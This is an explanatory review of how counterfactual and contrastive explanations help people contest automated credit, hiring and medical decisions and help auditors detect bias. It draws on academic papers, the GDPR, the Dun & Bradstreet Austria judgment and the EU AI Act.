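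Freiesleben and colleagues also consider Anchors, a method that looks for a few conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same output. It might find that the model refuses nearly everyone who wants a loan for longer than 31 months. If large savings are reason enough to accept someone, as people believe, and enough applicants with large savings want such long loans, the model must be making some wrong decisions, but the applicant still doesn't know whether hers is one of them.

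All this assumes that the intuitions are correct, and often they are not. Freiesleben and colleagues mention two applicants aged 17 and 18, whom a bank may treat differently because only one is legally an adult. Any threshold creates the same problem. If the threshold is 0.8, even a perfect model will accept someone with a probability of 0.801 and refuse someone with 0.799. The rule that similar people should get the same decision therefore cannot hold for every pair of applicants, and it is least reliable near the threshold, where Anna needs it.

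The refused applicant in the German example had a much stronger reason to doubt the refusal than the small difference between the two loan amounts. The researchers had let the tree grow without limit, so it fitted its training data too closely. It judged 68 per cent of the test cases correctly, while lending to everyone would have been correct in 70 per cent. The error rates in the paper imply that slightly more than half of the people the tree refused had good credit, but no explanation of a single decision would include this.

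### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision by the bank's own standards. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally well-supported models disagree. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people.

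Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, and 60 of them refuse an applicant while 40 accept her. If refusing her is epistemically correct, 40 of the models are wrong about her, and if accepting her is correct, 60 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the chance of error is always at least as large as the smaller share, provided that the data about the applicant are accurate. The argument also depends on the bank having no good reason to think its own model is better than the others.

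This evidence has an advantage over Anna's comparison with Beth because it concerns the applicant's own case, but it has a similar gap, since it doesn't prove that she should have got the loan. The 40 per cent is the chance of a mistake before anyone knows which model the bank will use. Once the bank's model has refused her, the refusal is wrong only if her true probability is above the threshold, and disagreement between the models doesn't establish that. The disagreement does show that her result depended heavily on chance, which is a good reason for a person to review the decision.

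She has a stronger case if the bank used incorrect data. It may have an old record of her employment, a debt counted twice, or a court judgment against someone with the same name. If she can prove the correct values, and the bank's model would accept her with them, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. To make this argument, she needs to see the data and find out what the model does with the corrected version. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access.

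The answer to a what-if query is a counterfactual explanation. It is evidence of a mistake if the altered input is the true one, and otherwise it is only advice for the future. A program that searches for the smallest change does not check whether the altered input is true, so it finds evidence of a mistake only by chance.

Their remaining kind, overruling evidence, is information the model did not use. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts of her essay. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the software measured, but not given the drafts as well. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor with extra information makes no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, than one without it. In practice, usually no model includes the drafts, so the student has to persuade a person. Some mistakes are impossible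 to prove in advance, as when all the evidence suggests an applicant will not repay a loan, but she wins the lottery and repays it.

### What counterfactuals catch and miss

Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. This narrow definition covers only individual decisions, and they assume for simplicity that a machine makes these alone. The definition leaves out whether anyone should use the model at all, which some other writers count as part of contestability.

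However, justifying a review of a decision can take weaker evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues require for overturning one. For Huang and Grote, a serious possibility of error is enough to justify a review. By this standard, Anna may have a case for review. If she and Beth should have got the same decision, one of the two decisions was wrong, and it could well have been hers.

Counterfactuals are most useful for exposing discrimination. "You would have been offered an interview if you had been white" may be enough on its own to challenge a decision, because race should not have counted. It identifies a fault in this decision, however the model treats similar people. Freiesleben and colleagues' theorems don't apply here, because they cover mistaken predictions, and a discriminatory decision can be accurate. For example, the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues computed for law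 students revealed that the predictions depended on race.

A counterfactual is often only part of what someone needs to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers rejected him on the basis of personality tests. To contest a rejection, he would need to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness had lowered his score and that the illness did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this last point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have none.

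People may also not get the counterfactual they need, because many are true at once. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. A program that reports the smallest change might mention only his experience. An employer who can choose which explanation to give has a reason to leave out Kenji's race. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking". Mittelstadt and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 2019.

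Giving people every relevant counterfactual is impractical. A woman who is not white might still be rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but accepted if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of features as well as single ones. Three such features give 7 possible changes, counting single features and combinations, and ten give 1,023. Even these tests can miss indirect discrimination. If a model uses people's postcodes but not their race, changing the race on an application has no effect, although the postcode may stand in for race.

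A model that is accurate in general can be wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not have been at high risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so this reason does not apply to him. He can use the counterfactual to see which part of the prediction to challenge. If his diagnosis changes the prediction, it is what Freiesleben and colleagues would call overruling evidence.

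In this example, a review might not change the result. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction could be correct even though the reason for it was wrong. Yaojun has good grounds for asking the hospital to look again, but not for insisting that his risk is low. He also needs to know a good deal of medicine to see the problem.

Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Aisha, another of Huang and Grote's examples, is refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank tells her that she would have got the mortgage with a ratio below some figure, she can work out that hers is already lower, and she will notice the mistake. But if the counterfactual is about her savings instead, she learns nothing about the error. It would be much simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

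### Letting people choose what to test

Huang and Grote suggest letting people test their own counterfactuals. Behm could ask what would have happened if he had scored higher on the test, and then if he had been of another race. Employers would have less opportunity to choose the most convenient explanation, and applicants could use what they know about their own lives.

The number of queries would have to be limited, because with enough of them someone could reconstruct the model or work out private information about the people in its training data. A person would therefore need to choose her queries well. She might start with the explanation she finds most plausible, or spread her queries across different subjects, such as her finances and her background. But she may not know where to start. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but he may not have realised that it could matter to a personality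 test.

For this reason, Huang and Grote would also provide caseworkers who understand the model, the law and the field. The caseworkers seem at least as important as the queries. In the experiment by Kölmel and colleagues, people who could control how a program generated counterfactuals understood the classifier no better than people who could not. Caseworkers would be expensive, though, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

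Both papers hold that ordinary counterfactual explanations are not enough, and that people should be able to check the data about them and try a limited number of inputs on the model. They disagree more about how organisations respond to a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to make decisions that are correct by its own standards, and so will respond to good evidence, though they acknowledge that many real disputes are not like this. Diakopoulos cites research on dozens of real cases, in which organisations denied responsibility, withheld information or delayed the process. In such cases, better evidence is of limited use to someone who cannot make the organisation respond to it.

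Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests whether people would find more errors with the access it recommends.

### What European law requires

Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. This right has exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must at least allow the person to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

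The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted these articles in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, its judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

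The Court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. It said the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and challenge it. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet the requirement.

The judgment also says that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. This allows national courts to accept such information but does not require organisations to provide it. It also does not clearly approve of giving people a single counterfactual. The preceding paragraph says that the person must be able to understand which of her data the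 organisation used, and a counterfactual that mentions only her income would not tell her that.

This partly conflicts with Freiesleben and colleagues' view that organisations should not be able to satisfy the GDPR with explanations of this kind alone. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates the duty to inform people from the right to contest. Telling someone how different data would have changed the result might fulfil the duty under Article 15(1)(h), even if it is not enough to win a challenge under Article 22.

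Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that people may already have a legal right to the evidence they recommend. Their case is strong for incorrect data, since the Court confirms that another part of Article 15 lets people check the data about them. Submitting overruling evidence also fits well with the right to express one's point of view. What-if access is less certain, because the Court does not say that people may choose which variations to ask about. Predictive multiplicity looks hardest to include, since the Court refers to the procedure an organisation actually applied, and the organisation did not use the other models.

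Organisations may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that they must then give the information to the relevant authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The GDPR's right to contest covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring and recruitment, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86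 applies only where other European Union law does not already provide the same right. It does not require the explanation to compare the decision with an alternative.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The amendment left the start date of Article 86 unchanged, but the postponed rules include those that define which systems count as high-risk, so an organisation might argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. Someone whose application a bank refuses before then has a firmer basis in the GDPR, if no person had a real part in the decision.

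## Can auditors use contrastive explanations to check a model?

An auditor wants to know how a model treats many people, whereas someone who contests a refusal has to show what went wrong in her own case. The auditor might check, for example, whether the model refuses women loans that it would give to men with similar finances. Often she can't see the model's parameters and can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because the outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice.

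Some audits need only a model's outputs. To compare how often a lender refuses men and women, an auditor needs the decisions but not the reasons for them. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) found that an auditor can accurately estimate differences between groups even when several different models fit all the answers she has received. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) also measures differences between groups, and uses fewer queries by choosing its inputs carefully. It tested a hate speech detector and a language model that guessed people's professions from their biographies, and used explanations in neither audit. Explanations are more useful when the auditor wants to know which features a model relies on.

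### What one counterfactual can reveal

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features, a and b, using the formula 3a + 4b − 20, and approves anyone who scores at least zero. An applicant with a = 2 and b = 1 scores −10. An auditor who sees just the refusal learns only that this applicant falls below the threshold.

Now suppose the lender also supplies the nearest counterfactual, measuring distance in a straight line. This is an applicant with a = 3.2 and b = 2.6, who scores zero. The changes in a and b are 1.2 and 1.6, which have the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 4. The ratio would be the same for any other applicant, because the shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at right angles. If the auditor knows that the formula is linear, she can tell that both features matter and that b counts for a third more than a. She can also work out the boundary, 3a + 4b = 20, and so predict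 all the lender's other decisions.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proves that one truthful counterfactual of this kind is enough to determine whether a linear model is sensitive to a given feature. A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone would change the output for some input. Without explanations, the auditor could test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the output in 1 per cent of pairs, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding a pair where the output changes.

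This saving depends on how the lender measures distance. If it adds up absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues preferred, and both features are on the same scale, the nearest counterfactual keeps a at 2 and raises b to 3.5. That is simpler advice for the applicant, but it could lead an auditor to think that a doesn't matter. The proof also assumes that every feature can take any value, so the counterfactual might change a code for sex from 0 to 0.3. The saving also requires the lender to find the nearest counterfactual, because an auditor who searches for it herself uses up queries.

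The result does not hold for curved boundaries. Suppose the lender approves anyone for whom a² + b² is at least 25. The nearest counterfactual for an applicant with a = 3 and b = 0 raises a to 5 and leaves b unchanged, while for an applicant with a = 0 and b = 3 it raises b to 5 and leaves a unchanged. The direction of the shortest route to the boundary depends on where the applicant starts, so each counterfactual describes only the part of the boundary that it reaches.

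If the nearest counterfactual changes a feature, the model is sensitive to that feature, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. Undoing that one change would give an input closer to the original, and any closer input must still get the original output. The counterfactual and this closer input therefore differ only in that feature but get different outputs. So an auditor can draw conclusions from a feature that a truthful nearest counterfactual changes, but usually not from one it leaves unchanged.

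Yadav and colleagues also studied decision trees, where the explanation is the path of tests that an input follows. With trees up to 15 levels deep, their method took 10 queries on average to detect that a model trained on census records used gender, compared with 160 for random testing. On credit records, it took 54 queries to detect the use of sex, compared with 905. These results support the use of explanations in general rather than contrastive explanations in particular, because a path through a tree does not include a foil. The evidence for counterfactuals is the proof about linear models.

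### Comparing what a model demands of each group

An auditor can also collect counterfactuals for many people the model refused and compare the changes that different groups would have to make. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a study of credit and reoffending predictions in which some groups had to change more features, and by larger amounts, to get the same result.

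In *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) look for a single change that would help many members of a group. They tested their tool, FACTS, on a model that uses American census records from the Adult data set to predict whether someone has a high income. One subgroup was married, full-time clerical workers predicted to have low incomes. Working overtime in an executive or managerial job would have reversed the prediction for 72 per cent of the men, but no single change that the tool considered would have reversed it for as many as 70 per cent of the women.

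The 70 per cent threshold can make a difference look larger than it is. Among never-married white people in their forties, the same measure showed bias against men. Being married would have reversed the prediction for 70.5 per cent of the women, while no change reached the threshold for the men. FACTS ranked this subgroup as the most unfair by that measure, but four of its nine other measures showed no unfairness there. The shares of men and women whom some change would have helped differed by only 11 percentage points.

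Averages can also mislead, because one extreme case can make a whole group look worse off. Kavouras and colleagues imagine a company where five employees of each race have missed a promotion. The changes they need take an average effort of 2 for one race and 2.2 for the other, but the second average is high because one person needs a change that takes an effort of 6. If nobody can manage an effort above 2, then 80 per cent of the second group can get the promotion, compared with 60 per cent of the first.

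A comparison of refused people also leaves out how many there are in each group. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) describe two groups of equal size, with 1,000 refusals in one and 100 in the other. If the average refused person needs the same effort to get approved in both groups, the usual measure shows no unfairness, although the first group's total effort is ten times as large. They propose multiplying the average effort by the group's refusal rate. Their stricter measure counts only people who should have been approved, such as applicants who would have repaid.

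### When the protected attribute is missing

If a bank leaves sex out of its model, no counterfactual explanation of the model's decisions will mention sex. The model may still be unfair, because other features can act as proxies for sex.

Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, removed gender from the Adult data and trained a model to predict it from the remaining features. Given one random man and one random woman, this gender model correctly identified which was which about 94 per cent of the time. They then generated 100 counterfactuals for each person with an unfavourable income prediction, and used the gender model to predict the gender of each altered profile. Women's profiles switched to "male" far more often than men's switched to "female". With one way of generating counterfactuals,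 the gap was 67 to 74 percentage points for all seven ordinary income models they tested.

Cornacchia and colleagues treat this as evidence of discrimination, but it is better seen as a reason to investigate. In these records, men are about 20 percentage points more likely than women to have high incomes. A profile altered to look like a high earner's will therefore tend to look more like a man's, even if the model treats men and women with the same income alike. For each of the same seven models, the share of high earners it correctly identified differed by only 2 to 8 percentage points between men and women.

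Other methods look for features that stand in for a protected attribute. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes one called PreCoF, which trains a model without the protected attribute and compares how often each feature changes in the two groups' counterfactuals. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates how much such features shift each person's score. On the Adult data, these features raised men's scores by 7.49 points on average and lowered women's by 7.95.

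People who read explanations can easily miss a feature that stands in for a protected trait such as gender. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 350 crowd workers predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model deliberately biased against women. In one version the model used gender, and in the other it used the applicant's university, with several women's colleges among the options. Feature attributions helped people notice the unfairness when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both versions, people who saw the attributions approved fewer women.

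After the researchers told participants about the bias, those with explanations were better at recognising it in the university version, and their decisions became fairer. The study did not test contrastive explanations. But to see the bias in a counterfactual that changed only the university, a person would have to know, or think to check, which universities were women's colleges.

### Why was A approved but B refused?

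An auditor with a file of past decisions can ask why the model decided differently about two real people, which Miller calls a bi-factual question. Using real people avoids the unrealistic cases that can result from inventing altered ones, and the answer may point to a feature she had not thought of testing.

Suppose the lender with the formula 3a + 4b − 20 approved applicant A (a = 4, b = 3), who scored 4, and refused applicant B (a = 2, b = 1), who scored −10. Feature a accounts for 6 points of the 14-point difference and feature b for 8. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) makes this kind of calculation for credit models. It takes the difference in predicted risk between a declined applicant and an approved one and divides it among their features.

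The division doesn't show how the features combine. If B had A's value for feature a, the score would be −4, and with A's value for feature b it would be −2. The lender would refuse B in either case, so the applicants get different decisions only because they differ in both features. An auditor with query access can discover this by swapping values, which takes two queries here but far more when the applicants differ in many features.

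Other tools also give only part of the answer. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) lists what two cases have in common and how they differ. In its example, two loan applicants each have a monthly income of 5,000. The ineligible applicant has monthly debts of 2,000 and a credit score of 680, while the eligible one has debts of 1,000 and a score of 700. The list doesn't show whether the debts, the credit score or both led to the different outcomes.

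*Why this and not that?* defines a fuller answer as what the two cases share and what is different about each, which together must guarantee both outcomes. Its prototype solves three related problems but not this one. Koopmann and colleagues' program answers such questions, but for databases of facts and rules. Davidson and colleagues' method compares whole groups of flagged and normal cases. Tools that identify the decisive differences between two people for an ordinary classifier seem to be rare.

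### Explanations from the organisation under audit

Yadav and colleagues' savings depend on truthful explanations, but the organisation under audit can supply misleading ones. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied whether an auditor could check explanations against the model's other decisions. Methods such as LIME and Anchors describe how a model behaves in a region around one case, so the auditor needs to see several other cases from the same region. When cases have many features, these regions are often tiny. If a region contains one case in a million, the auditor would need about a million cases to expect one from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users could never make this check, and that an outside auditor would need more access to the model.

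Checking an explanation can also take more work than the explanation saves. An Anchors explanation, for example, includes a figure for how often the model's output stays the same under the conditions the method has found, and Yadav and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples needed to check that figure. To be 95 per cent sure that it is accurate to within one percentage point, an auditor would need about 18,400 samples, compared with the 300 random pairs in the earlier example. Yadav and colleagues recommend random testing instead if the auditor thinks the organisation is likely to lie.

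This is a strong argument for giving auditors direct access to the model, so that they can compute explanations themselves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan et al., 2024) argues more broadly that auditors who can see a model's parameters can interpret it more thoroughly and test it harder, and that those who can see its training data and documentation can decide better what to test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that very broad access could harm a company's competitive position or help attackers. Yadav and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs to keep the model confidential, though they have not built this into their method.

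According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), explainability is a key principle of the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not specify techniques for achieving it in audits.

### Research with auditors

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 examine how working auditors use explanations, and the closest ones do not test contrastive explanations. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) draws on 20 interviews about AI explanations in finance but does not focus on auditing. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people audited generative AI both with and without help from AI agents.

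The researchers then showed the audit records to four practitioners who work on responsible AI. The practitioners wanted to know how much of the system's behaviour the audit had covered, how the auditors and agents had arrived at their findings, and whether they could reproduce the failures after a fix. A contrastive explanation could help with the second question by showing what made the difference in a particular failure, but it would not show how many other failures the audit had missed.
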